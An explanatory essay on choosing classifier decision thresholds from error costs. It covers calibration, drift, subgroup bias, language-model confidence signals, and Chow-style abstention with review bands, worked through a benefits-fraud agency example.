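Medical researchers often use the threshold a patient or doctor chooses to infer how they weigh the two kinds of error. If a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%, Van Calster and colleagues report. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations to treat one cancer properly, while one who chooses 40% accepts up to 1.5.

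As with Berk's forecasts, these ratios describe the trade-off for a case right at the threshold, not the overall counts. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, which allows up to nine unnecessary operations per cancer, ADNEX flagged 414 malignant tumours and only 164 benign ones in the study that Van Calster and colleagues use.

A threshold of 0.5 gives the two kinds of error equal weight, so it isn't neutral when one is worse than the other. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, which evaluates a model for detecting the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA, uses 0.5 as a "neutral" reference point for reporting results but acknowledges this equal weighting.

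### The objection that some harms have no price

The agency has to use some threshold, and any threshold implies a price for harms like being falsely accused of fraud. Some people will object that nobody can put a price on such a harm. But if the agency refuses to discuss the price and leaves the threshold at 0.5, it treats cutting off an honest family's income as no worse than losing $1,000 to a fraudster, and very few of those people would agree with that.

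The costs don't have to be in money either, because the formula needs only their ratio. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as possible costs. People have stated ratios even for very serious harms. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, for example, wrote that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. If we read that as a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is about 0.91, close to the agency's.

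I think this answers the claim that pricing is impossible, but it leaves some of the objection standing.

 

The implied ratio describes how the agency behaves, not how it should. An official who uses a threshold of 0.5 without having chosen it hasn't judged the two errors to be equally bad, and working out the ratio only gives that official a reason to consider whether they are.

It also matters who bears each cost. A patient deciding about a biopsy bears the costs of both errors, so a doctor can use that patient's own threshold. In the benefits case, the claimant suffers if benefits are wrongly stopped, while taxpayers gain if fraud is caught. Claimants never agreed to that trade-off, however carefully the cost ratio was estimated.

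Finally, some rights work as limits on what the agency may do rather than as costs to weigh. If a harm has any finite cost, a large enough sum of money justifies it. If a claim were worth $81,000 and a wrongful stop still cost $9,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and the agency would stop payment to someone with a 90% chance of being honest. Someone who believes that claimants have a right to be heard before they lose their income would reject this whatever the sum. Assigning an infinite cost to wrongful stops wouldn't express that view, because it would rule out every stop that was less than certain to be right. The right requires the agency to give notice and listen to the reply before it stops payment. The agency can respect this by ruling out automatic stops and using costs to choose among the remaining options.

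### When fraud becomes rarer

The threshold of 0.9 depends only on the costs, so it stays the same when the base rate changes, but the scores need correcting. If fraud falls from 2% of claims to 0.5%, a model built at the old rate will overstate the probability of fraud.

The correction is simplest in odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

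A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds have fallen from 1 to 49 to just 1 to 199, so the new odds are 9 × 49 ÷ 199, or about 2.2 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. Stopping that claim would now cost about $2,800 on average, compared with $690 for paying it, so the agency should no longer stop it. The agency can get the same decisions without adjusting the scores by raising the threshold to about 0.973.

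The formula works because the odds that a claim is fraudulent equal the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times more common claims like it are among frauds than among valid claims. Only the base-rate odds have changed.

The correction can be much larger when developers train a model on an artificial mix of cases. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that many medical models are trained on data in which the disease is more common than in practice. If the agency's developers had trained the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and valid claims, a score of 0.9 would mean a fraud probability of only about 0.16 when 2% of claims are fraudulent.

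Developers can also deliberately change the mix of training data to build the costs into the model, much as Berk did in Philadelphia. To make a default threshold of 0.5 equivalent to one of 0.9, they would give valid claims nine times their usual weight. But Elkan argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards.

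All of this assumes that only the proportions of fraudulent and valid claims have changed, and that each kind still looks as it did before. That could easily be false. If the fraud rate fell because the police broke up a ring of identity thieves, the remaining frauds would be of other kinds. If it fell because many low-risk pensioners began to claim, and the model already took age into account, the scores might need no correction.

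*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) shows that a model's error rates can change from one dataset to another. The study tested models that look for poor practices in the files programmers use to automate their work. One model's error rates on the main benchmark, combined with a base rate of 31.5%, implied a precision of 77.9% on a set of historical files. The actual precision was 71.7%, because the share of clean cases that the model wrongly flagged had risen from 9.5% to 14.9%.

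### Searching past cases for the threshold

A team can also choose a threshold without the formula, by trying every threshold on past cases with known answers and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, does this with data on 1,000 German loan applicants, 300 of them bad risks. Approving a bad risk is assigned a cost of 5, and refusing a good one a cost of 1.

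At the default threshold of 0.5, the total cost on the applicants held back for testing is 232. Refusing everyone would cost less, about 175. The threshold found by the search, 0.02, cuts the cost to 134.

The formula would give 1/6, or about 0.17. (A comment in the tutorial's code mistakenly gives 1/5, which is the cost ratio.) The gap between 0.17 and 0.02 suggests that the model's scores are poor estimates of probability, though with so few applicants some of it could be chance. Searching for the threshold with the lowest cost can make up for poor scores as long as they put cases in roughly the right order. ADNEX is a milder example. Its threshold should be 10% if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but Van Calster and colleagues found that 6% gave the lowest cost. The model had underestimated the risk, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

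The search has to use cases that the model wasn't trained on. When the tutorial's developers searched the training data, they got a threshold of 0.28, and a wide range of other thresholds looked almost as good, because the model had already been fitted to those cases. A search also needs plenty of cases near the threshold. The agency has only 200 frauds in 10,000 claims, and one wrongful stop costs as much as nine missed frauds, so a few unusual but honest claims could change the chosen threshold considerably.

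Elkan also calls the German cost matrix erroneous. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, yet the matrix charges 1 if the applicant would have repaid and 0 if not. This makes the totals misleading as accounts of the bank's money but doesn't affect the threshold, since the net costs of the two errors are still 1 and 5.

### Capping one error rate

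Another approach is to cap one kind of error and minimise the other. A hospital might insist on catching 95% of cancers, or the agency might allow no more than one wrongful stop per 1,000 valid claims. A cap is easy to explain and check, and may be the natural choice when the law sets a limit.

The disadvantage is that the cost of meeting a cap depends on the classifier and the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a demand for 90% sensitivity has no basis in decision theory, because it can require very different thresholds in different places. The agency's cap has the same problem. With 9,800 valid claims, it allows about ten wrongful stops. These cost about $88,000, so they are worthwhile only if the agency catches at least 89 frauds. If fraud fell to 0.5% of claims, the cap would still allow about ten wrongful stops, but catching all 50 frauds would save only $50,000.

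A team can use costs to choose a threshold while also keeping within fixed limits. *Partial VOROS* (2025) sets limits on precision and on the number of alerts, then looks for the best threshold for each cost ratio within those limits. It chooses the thresholds on one set of hospital records and tests them on another, as a hospital would have to do in practice.

### Why F1 hides a cost judgement

Many machine-learning teams choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity:

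F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

The formula for F1 contains no costs, but it implies some. Its numerator is twice the number of correctly flagged cases, and its denominator is the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more case with probability *p* of being positive therefore adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. So if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

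Since F1 can't exceed 1, that threshold can't exceed 0.5. Maximising F1 therefore means treating a false positive as no worse than a false negative, but the agency thinks it is nine times worse. The implied ratio also changes with the quality of the classifier, even though that doesn't affect how much harm an error does. The agency's screen has an F1 of 0.41. If that were the highest it could reach, the threshold would be about 0.21, implying that a wrongful stop is about a quarter as bad as a missed fraud.

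The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, has a similar problem. Van Calster and colleagues point out that it is highest when the threshold equals the base rate. For the agency that is 0.02, which implies that a missed fraud is 49 times as bad as a wrongful stop.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, compared five rules on the same simulated scores. One case in ten was positive, and a false negative cost 20 times as much as a false positive. They chose each threshold on 2,000 cases and tested it on another 2,000:

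| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Precision | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 0.280 | 95% | 35% | 274.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.353 | 92% | 44% | 279.5 |
| Highest Youden index | 0.415 | 89% | 50% | 308.0 |
| Default | 0.500 | 82% | 60% | 414.0 |
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 78% | 70% | 473.5 |

The F1 threshold cost the most, about 70% more than the threshold found by searching for the lowest cost. The 95% rule did slightly better than that search, probably by luck, and a cap of 80% would have done much worse. The example favours low thresholds because missed cases are so expensive. The order could well be different with the agency's costs.

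### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit, which is common in medical research, makes the cost judgement explicit. For a threshold *t* and *n* cases,

net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

The last factor, the implied cost ratio, converts false positives into the same units as true positives. For the agency's screen, with a cost ratio of 9, net benefit is 0.018 − 0.049 × 9, or −0.423. Over 10,000 claims, stopping every flagged claim is as bad as missing 4,230 extra frauds. At $1,000 each, that is $4.23 million, which equals the difference between the two policies in the previous section.

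A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, along with the net benefit of acting on every case and of acting on none, which is always zero. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if it beats both alternatives. For ADNEX at 10%, net benefit is 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman extensive surgery. The gain is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no additional unnecessary operations. ADNEX beats both alternatives throughout the clinicians' range of 5% to 40%, so the clinicians don't need to agree on a threshold before deciding to use it.

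Decision curves are less helpful when two models' curves cross, because each model is then better at some thresholds. Researchers could average over the thresholds, which the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) in effect does. But the Brier score covers every threshold from 0 to 1, including ones that no doctor would use. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* therefore recommends net benefit at thresholds that patients might choose.

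In their critique of accuracy, Flores and colleagues propose averaging over only the plausible range of thresholds. Before calculating the Brier score, they move any prediction outside the range to its nearest end, then subtract the score that perfect predictions would get. They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, using the published thresholds for offering the preventive drug tamoxifen, which run from 1.66% to 3%. A model adjusted for a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. Within the plausible range, however, its score was about 18% better than theirs, so a hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the most useful model.

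### When costs and base rates are uncertain

If the agency is unsure about a cost, it should average the possible costs, not the thresholds they lead to. Suppose a wrongful stop is equally likely to cost $3,000 or $15,000. The average is $9,000, so the best threshold is still 0.9. The thresholds for the two costs are 0.75 and about 0.94, and their average, 0.84, is too low.

Small mistakes in the threshold add little to the expected cost. The average extra cost of making the wrong choice on a claim is the difference between its probability and the correct threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two error costs. Stopping a claim with a probability of 0.88 wastes $200 on average, while stopping one with a probability of 0.5 wastes $4,000.

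The base rate may be uncertain too. The paper on clinical priorities by Flores and colleagues handles this by fixing the costs and averaging net benefit over a range of base rates. The average is even in log odds, so that the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 has its midpoint near 1 in 1,000. They warn that letting the costs vary as well produces formulas that are hard to interpret. The agency can simply calculate the threshold for several combinations. For a model built when 2% of claims were fraudulent, these are the scores at which it should stop payment:

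| Cost of a wrongful stop | 0.5% fraudulent | 2% fraudulent | 5% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.924 | 0.750 | 0.538 |
| $9,000 | 0.973 | 0.900 | 0.777 |
| $15,000 | 0.984 | 0.938 | 0.853 |

In all nine cases, the agency should pay claims that score below 0.538 and stop those that score above 0.984. For scores in between, the right decision depends on the assumptions. A later section considers using two thresholds and having people review the claims that fall between them.

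The base rate affects the threshold about as much as the costs do. A fall in fraud from 2% to 0.5% has the same effect as a fourfold rise in the cost of a wrongful stop. The base rate is also much easier to estimate than the costs. If staff checked 1,000 claims at random, they would expect to find about 20 frauds at a base rate of 2% and about five at 0.5%, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart.

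## Whether the system's stated confidence can be trusted

The agency's threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if about 90% of the claims that score 0.9 are fraudulent. A system is calibrated if every score matches the observed frequency of positive cases. For example, 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 are positive.

A system can be calibrated without being useful. A screen that gave every claim a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, because 2% of claims are fraudulent, but it wouldn't help anyone find the frauds. The scores also need to rank frauds above valid claims. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

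A system can also rank perfectly and still have badly wrong probabilities. Suppose a screen gives all 200 frauds a score of 0.97, 100 honest but unusual claims a score of 0.92, and every other claim less than 0.1. The screen's AUROC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.9, the agency stops the 100 honest claims along with the frauds, which costs $900,000, while paying every claim would have cost $200,000. If all the scores were halved, the ranking would still be perfect, but no claim would reach 0.9, so the agency would pay every fraud. In both cases another threshold would avoid every error, but the cost formula doesn't produce it because the formula assumes the scores are accurate probabilities.

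Published accuracy figures often don't show when a system's stated confidence is unreliable. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, reports that medical machine-learning studies leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest check is a reliability diagram. The team sorts past cases into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), then plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average score. If the system is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

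Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases into bins by score, measures the gap between each bin's average score and its share of positives, and averages those gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all cases.

A low ECE can hide a serious problem. Suppose 9,900 claims have an average score of 0.014, and 1.4% of them are fraudulent. The other 100 claims have an average score of 0.95, but only 60 of them are fraudulent. The gap in the top bin is 0.35, but that bin holds only 1% of the claims, so the ECE is 0.0035. If the agency trusted the scores and stopped those 100 claims, it would do $360,000 of harm to prevent $60,000 of fraud. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a measure for threshold decisions, the cutoff calibration error, which is the largest total error over any range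 of scores. It would also be 0.0035 here, because it also weights error by the number of cases. The agency would do better to look directly at claims that score near 0.9.

ECE also depends on how the team chooses the bins, and chance variation within bins makes it come out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. A small test set can therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

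ECE's most important weakness for deciding which cases to automate is that it ignores ranking, meaning whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small language model answer about 10,700 questions, nearly all about a supplied passage, and it got 81% right. The ECE of the model's stated confidence was only 0.07, largely because most of the stated values were close to the overall accuracy. A separate predictor, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state, had a much worse ECE of 0.22. But if the automated answers had to be 95% accurate, the trained predictor made it possible to automate 62% of all answers, while the stated confidence allowed none.

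The Brier score from the previous section reflects both properties. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error here is like ECE, but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how much the share of positives differs from bin to bin, so it is higher when the scores separate the cases well. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Before any correction, the trained predictor had a calibration error of 0.07 and a resolution of 0.064. These almost cancelled out, so its Brier score was no better than that of a constant guess of 81%, even though it was by far the best at picking out wrong answers. Looking at the parts separately is useful because calibration error is much easier to fix than poor resolution.

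### Repairing the scores

To correct the scores, a team uses cases with known answers that it didn't use for training to fit a rule that converts each score into a better probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never goes down. It can follow more complicated patterns, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities using a single number, called the temperature. With two classes, it divides the logarithm of the odds by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.81, and the agency would no longer stop the claim. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this was often the most effective correction for the neural networks of the time, whose probabilities had become less reliable even as their accuracy improved.

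These methods change the scores but keep the cases in the same order, apart from ties that isotonic regression can create. Platt scaling cut the ECE of Alves and Vermeersch's trained predictor from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its AUROC at 0.88. These methods can't help much if right and wrong answers already get the same scores.

A repair can also make the probabilities worse. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried temperature scaling on Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each. They fitted the temperatures on a small set of labelled cases. On new cases, the probabilities improved for one task and got worse for two others. The agency could easily have the same trouble, because it most needs the curve to be right near 0.9, and only a few dozen claims in 10,000 may score there. It should test the repaired scores on a further set of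 claims before relying on them.

### Drift after deployment

Even a careful repair can go out of date. In the previous section's example, when fraud fell from 2% to 0.5%, a score of 0.9 came to mean a probability of 0.69. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a heart-disease model began to overestimate risk in later years. Earlier research had found that heart disease was becoming less common in British general practice.

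People's reactions to a model can also cause drift, and *Beyond P-Values* (2026) raises this risk for hospitals. If doctors treat patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the scores start to look too high.

A model's calibration can worsen while its accuracy stays the same, so a team that monitors only accuracy can miss the problem. Recalibrating is easy once the team has new outcomes, but these may take a long time to arrive. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit-risk models on later borrowers and found an expected calibration error of 0.07 to 0.08. Recalibration removed 64% to 93% of this error, but it used the later borrowers' own outcomes, which a lender wouldn't know when deciding on their loans.

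### Good on average, wrong for one group

Suppose 100 claims score 0.9 and 90 of them are fraudulent, so the score is accurate overall. Eighty of the claims come from employees, and 76 of those are fraudulent (95%). The other 20 come from self-employed people, whose irregular incomes raise their scores, and only 14 of those are fraudulent (70%). A reliability diagram for all claims combined would not show this difference. Stopping one of the 20 self-employed claims costs $2,700 on average and paying it costs $700, so the agency should pay.

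*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes how researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, checked a model that was already in use. According to *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), they found both drift and subgroup bias and had to recalibrate the model. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) used American census and fundraising data and found that, in most cases, the calibration error measured across subgroups was significantly larger than the error for the whole population.

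A multicalibrated model is calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of its models and that doesn't require engineers to list the protected groups in advance. The main obstacle for a smaller organisation is having too little data. If 14 of 20 self-employed claims are fraudulent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The agency could tell that a score of 0.9 was too high for this group, but not what the score should be.

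### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A model can give a very high or very low score to a case unlike anything in its training data. In the earlier flood example, thousands of honest claimants suddenly have two addresses. If the model scores them at 0.95, the agency stops their payments, whereas at 0.6 a system that leaves uncertain cases undecided would have sent them to caseworkers. The caseworkers see only the cases with middling scores, so someone has to check a random sample of the cases the system decided alone to find errors among them.

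The study of kidney-disease models that also discusses Mount Sinai gives an extreme example of recalibration failing on new data. All five models ranked patients perfectly on data from the original source, and isotonic regression reduced the ECE to zero. On patients from a different source, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, about the same as guessing, and the ECE was above 0.68 for every model. This was a deliberate stress test, in which the new data lacked seven of the 24 inputs and kidney disease was much less common. A hospital would hopefully notice the missing inputs.

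The decline that Alves and Vermeersch measured is probably more typical. They tested their trained predictor on six new sets of questions, on which the language model got 65% right, compared with 81% on familiar questions. The predictor still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But with the threshold unchanged, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 12%. Getting back to 5% would have meant automating only 21% of the answers, compared with 62% on familiar questions.

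### Confidence signals in language models

A language model writes text, so a team that uses one to sort cases has to choose how to get a confidence score. The team can ask the model to state a probability, use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or word fragments) in its answer, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree.

Models' stated confidence used to be very unreliable. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) listed calibration errors of 34 to 89 percentage points for models that got at most about 25% of its expert-level questions right. Overconfidence looked worse on this test than it would on ordinary work, because the test included only questions that earlier models had failed.

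Some newer models do far better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with a minute per question and internet access. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, did worst at 0.367.

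A model whose stated confidence is accurate on one task may be overconfident on another. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on much harder work, having it choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle, so they were still of some use for ranking the conjectures.

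Training partly explains why stated confidence can be unreliable. When a model is rewarded only for correct answers, reporting doubt earns no reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for accurate confidence, but that may not be enough. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, even models trained this way stated the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers.

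Token probabilities often rank answers better than stated confidence does, but the result depends on how the team measures them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text that came before each answer when they measured its probability. The average AUROC was 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.70, so which method ranked answers better depended on the preceding text.

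Agreement across repeated answers did best in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which tested Llama-3.3-70B on questions about tables. Five answers per question gave an expected calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.30 for stated confidence. However, the team pays for every extra answer, and a model can make the same mistake five times.

These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

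| Task and model | Stated confidence | Token probability | Repeated answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about tables, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 | – | 0.75 | *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* |
| General questions, five open models | 0.70 | 0.57–0.76 | – | Kim and Kang |
| Questions about a passage, gemma-2-2b | 0.57 | 0.80 | – | Alves and Vermeersch |

All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the numbers may understate what a team could get today. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods based on stated confidence, repeated answers or both, and found that none was consistently best, so a team has to test the options on its own cases.

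### Is confidence good enough to route by?

Li and colleagues make the best case for routing by confidence. They used Jev to judge which of two responses was better, accepted its confident verdicts, and sent the rest to GPT-6, a much more expensive model. With a threshold fixed in advance, 31% of the 1,610 pairs went to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

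This worked because Jev was rarely both confident and wrong. Only 21% of its errors on one benchmark and 12% on another came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 53% and 68%, so the same cutoff would have let through more than half of its mistakes. The approach also failed on some tasks, such as spotting false statements in general prose without reference material. Jev and two GPT models were right only 54% to 56% of the time on that task, but their average confidence was above 0.9.

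*Trace2Policy* (2026) reports that a system that decides appeals labelled its confidence "high" on 70% of the cases it got right and 64% of those it got wrong, which makes the label almost useless for choosing cases to review.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) raises a different objection, that other language models tend to share Jev's most confident errors. When grading work such as essays and chatbot replies, they gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Even with the best possible thresholds, passing Jev's uncertain cases to another of these models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single model. This is a good argument against expecting a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. It applies less to human reviewers, who may make different mistakes, but they can't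 correct confident errors if they see only the uncertain cases.

Sending uncertain cases to reviewers also has to save more than the reviews cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied content moderation where a review cost 64% as much as an uncaught mistake. GPT-4o mini made 150 mistakes in about 900 test decisions. Routing by token probability sent 339 decisions to reviewers, while a predictor trained on several signals, including token probabilities and stated confidence, sent 148. The reported costs imply that each method caught about 100 of the mistakes.

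Bachar and colleagues report that the trained predictor cut the total cost from $127 with no review to $38. But their formula counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice, first by not charging for the mistake and then by subtracting its cost from the cost of the review. Without the double counting, the trained predictor's total is about $120, roughly the same as with no review, and the total for routing by token probability is about $220, far more than with no review. Better confidence signals matter less when reviews are cheap compared with mistakes, as they probably are for an agency whose wrongful stops cost $9,000 each.

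## Letting the system leave uncertain cases undecided

So far the agency's software could only pay a claim or stop it. For a claim with a 50% chance of being fraudulent, paying costs less than stopping it, but still loses $500 on average. If a caseworker could find out whether the claim was fraudulent for $200, the agency would lose less by having one check. Abstention means the system leaves a case undecided instead of classifying it, usually so that a person can look at it.

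### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was studying how a machine should read numbers printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so his design had one channel for each character and another for rejecting the input. Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel.

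Chow gave every outcome a cost, including rejection. He allowed different misreadings to have different costs, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. If all errors cost the same, the best rule is simple:

reject the case if the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − *t*, where *t* = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

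If a misread character costs $10, a manual check costs $1 and a correct reading costs nothing, *t* is 0.1. The machine should then read only the characters it has at least a 90% chance of reading correctly, because reading any other character would cost more than $1 on average. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats this rule as optimal, and shows that a newer approach based on ratios of probability densities can reproduce it.

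Rejecting a case also discards an answer that might have been right. In one of Chow's 1970 examples, two classes overlap, and a machine that always answers gets 12.5% of cases wrong. It can avoid every error by rejecting every case in the overlap, but those are 37.5% of all cases, and it would have got two-thirds of them right. A machine first rejects the cases it is most likely to get wrong, so further rejections prevent fewer and fewer errors.

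An inequality in Hellman and Raviv (1970), *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, implies that the rejection rate can't exceed the error rate without rejection divided by the rejection threshold *t*, so a maximum can be calculated in advance. If a system would get 5% of cases wrong when forced to answer, and it rejects every case with more than a 20% chance of error, it will reject at most 25% of all cases.

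### Two thresholds for unequal costs

The agency's two errors have very different costs, so it needs a version of the rule with a separate threshold for each. Assume for now that caseworkers never make mistakes and that each review costs *r*. For a claim with a probability *p* of being fraudulent, paying still costs *p* × C_FN on average and stopping costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Review is the cheapest option when *r* is smaller than both, which means

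*r* ÷ C_FN < *p* < 1 − *r* ÷ C_FP.

The scores between these two thresholds form the review band. At $200 per review, the agency's lower threshold is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.20, and its upper threshold is 1 − 200 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.978. The software pays claims that score below the band and stops those that score above it.

| Probability of fraud | Cost of paying | Cost of stopping | Cost of review | Saving from review |
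|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $100 | $8,100 | $200 | None: pay |
| 0.20 | $200 | $7,200 | $200 | $0 |
| 0.50 | $500 | $4,500 | $200 | $300 |
| 0.90 | $900 | $900 | $200 | $700 |
| 0.95 | $950 | $450 | $200 | $250 |
| 0.99 | $990 | $90 | $200 | None: stop |

Review saves the most at 0.9, the threshold the agency would use if it had no reviewers. Paying and stopping both cost $900 at that point, so a review can't be worth more than $900. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the general formula for this maximum, C_FP × C_FN ÷ (C_FP + C_FN). If a review cost more than that, the agency would go back to a single threshold. At $500 a review, the band would run from 0.50 to 0.944, and at $50 from 0.05 to 0.994.

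Reviews also make the disputed price of a wrongful stop matter less. That price affects only the upper threshold, which would be 0.933 if the price were $3,000 instead of $9,000, and 0.987 if it were $15,000. Without reviewers, the same two prices gave thresholds of 0.75 and 0.94. People who disagree about the harm by a factor of five can therefore agree on what to do with most claims.

The agency may also have decided on principle that software should never stop a payment by itself. It can follow that principle by extending the review band up to 1. Each claim above 0.978 would then cost $200 to review instead of less than $200 to stop, so the added cost is small.

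Even without using the scores, the agency could send all 670 flagged claims to caseworkers. The reviews would cost $134,000 and the 20 missed frauds $20,000, for a total of $154,000. Paying every claim would cost $200,000, and automatically stopping every flagged claim would cost $4.43 million. The agency could save more by leaving out any flagged claims with a fraud probability below 0.20, which aren't worth a review.

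### Why the band isn't centred on 0.5

When both errors cost the same, the cases most worth reviewing are those with a probability near 0.5, where the system is least sure of the answer. Under the two-class rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), the system rejects a case when its probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of rejection and an error costs 1. If *c* is 0.2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

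*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a team that has a fixed number of reviews and wants the most correct decisions. The chance that a review corrects an error is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is highest when *p* is 0.5, so the team should review the cases nearest to 0.5. If the team wants the highest F1 instead, the best position for the band changes, because the best single threshold for F1 is at or below 0.5.

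If the agency used the accuracy rule with a band from 0.2 to 0.8, its software would automatically stop a claim scored 0.85, at an average cost of $1,350, even though a caseworker could settle it for $200. Muric and Minton leave unequal costs out of their analysis but note that their method could include them.

Their simulations do show how the distribution of scores affects the need for review. They generated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. When the scores were evenly divided between the two ends, the best F1 with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93. Reviewing more cases raised it further, but by less and less. They also applied the method to their company's own record-matching system, which rarely gives scores near the middle, and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs sent to review.

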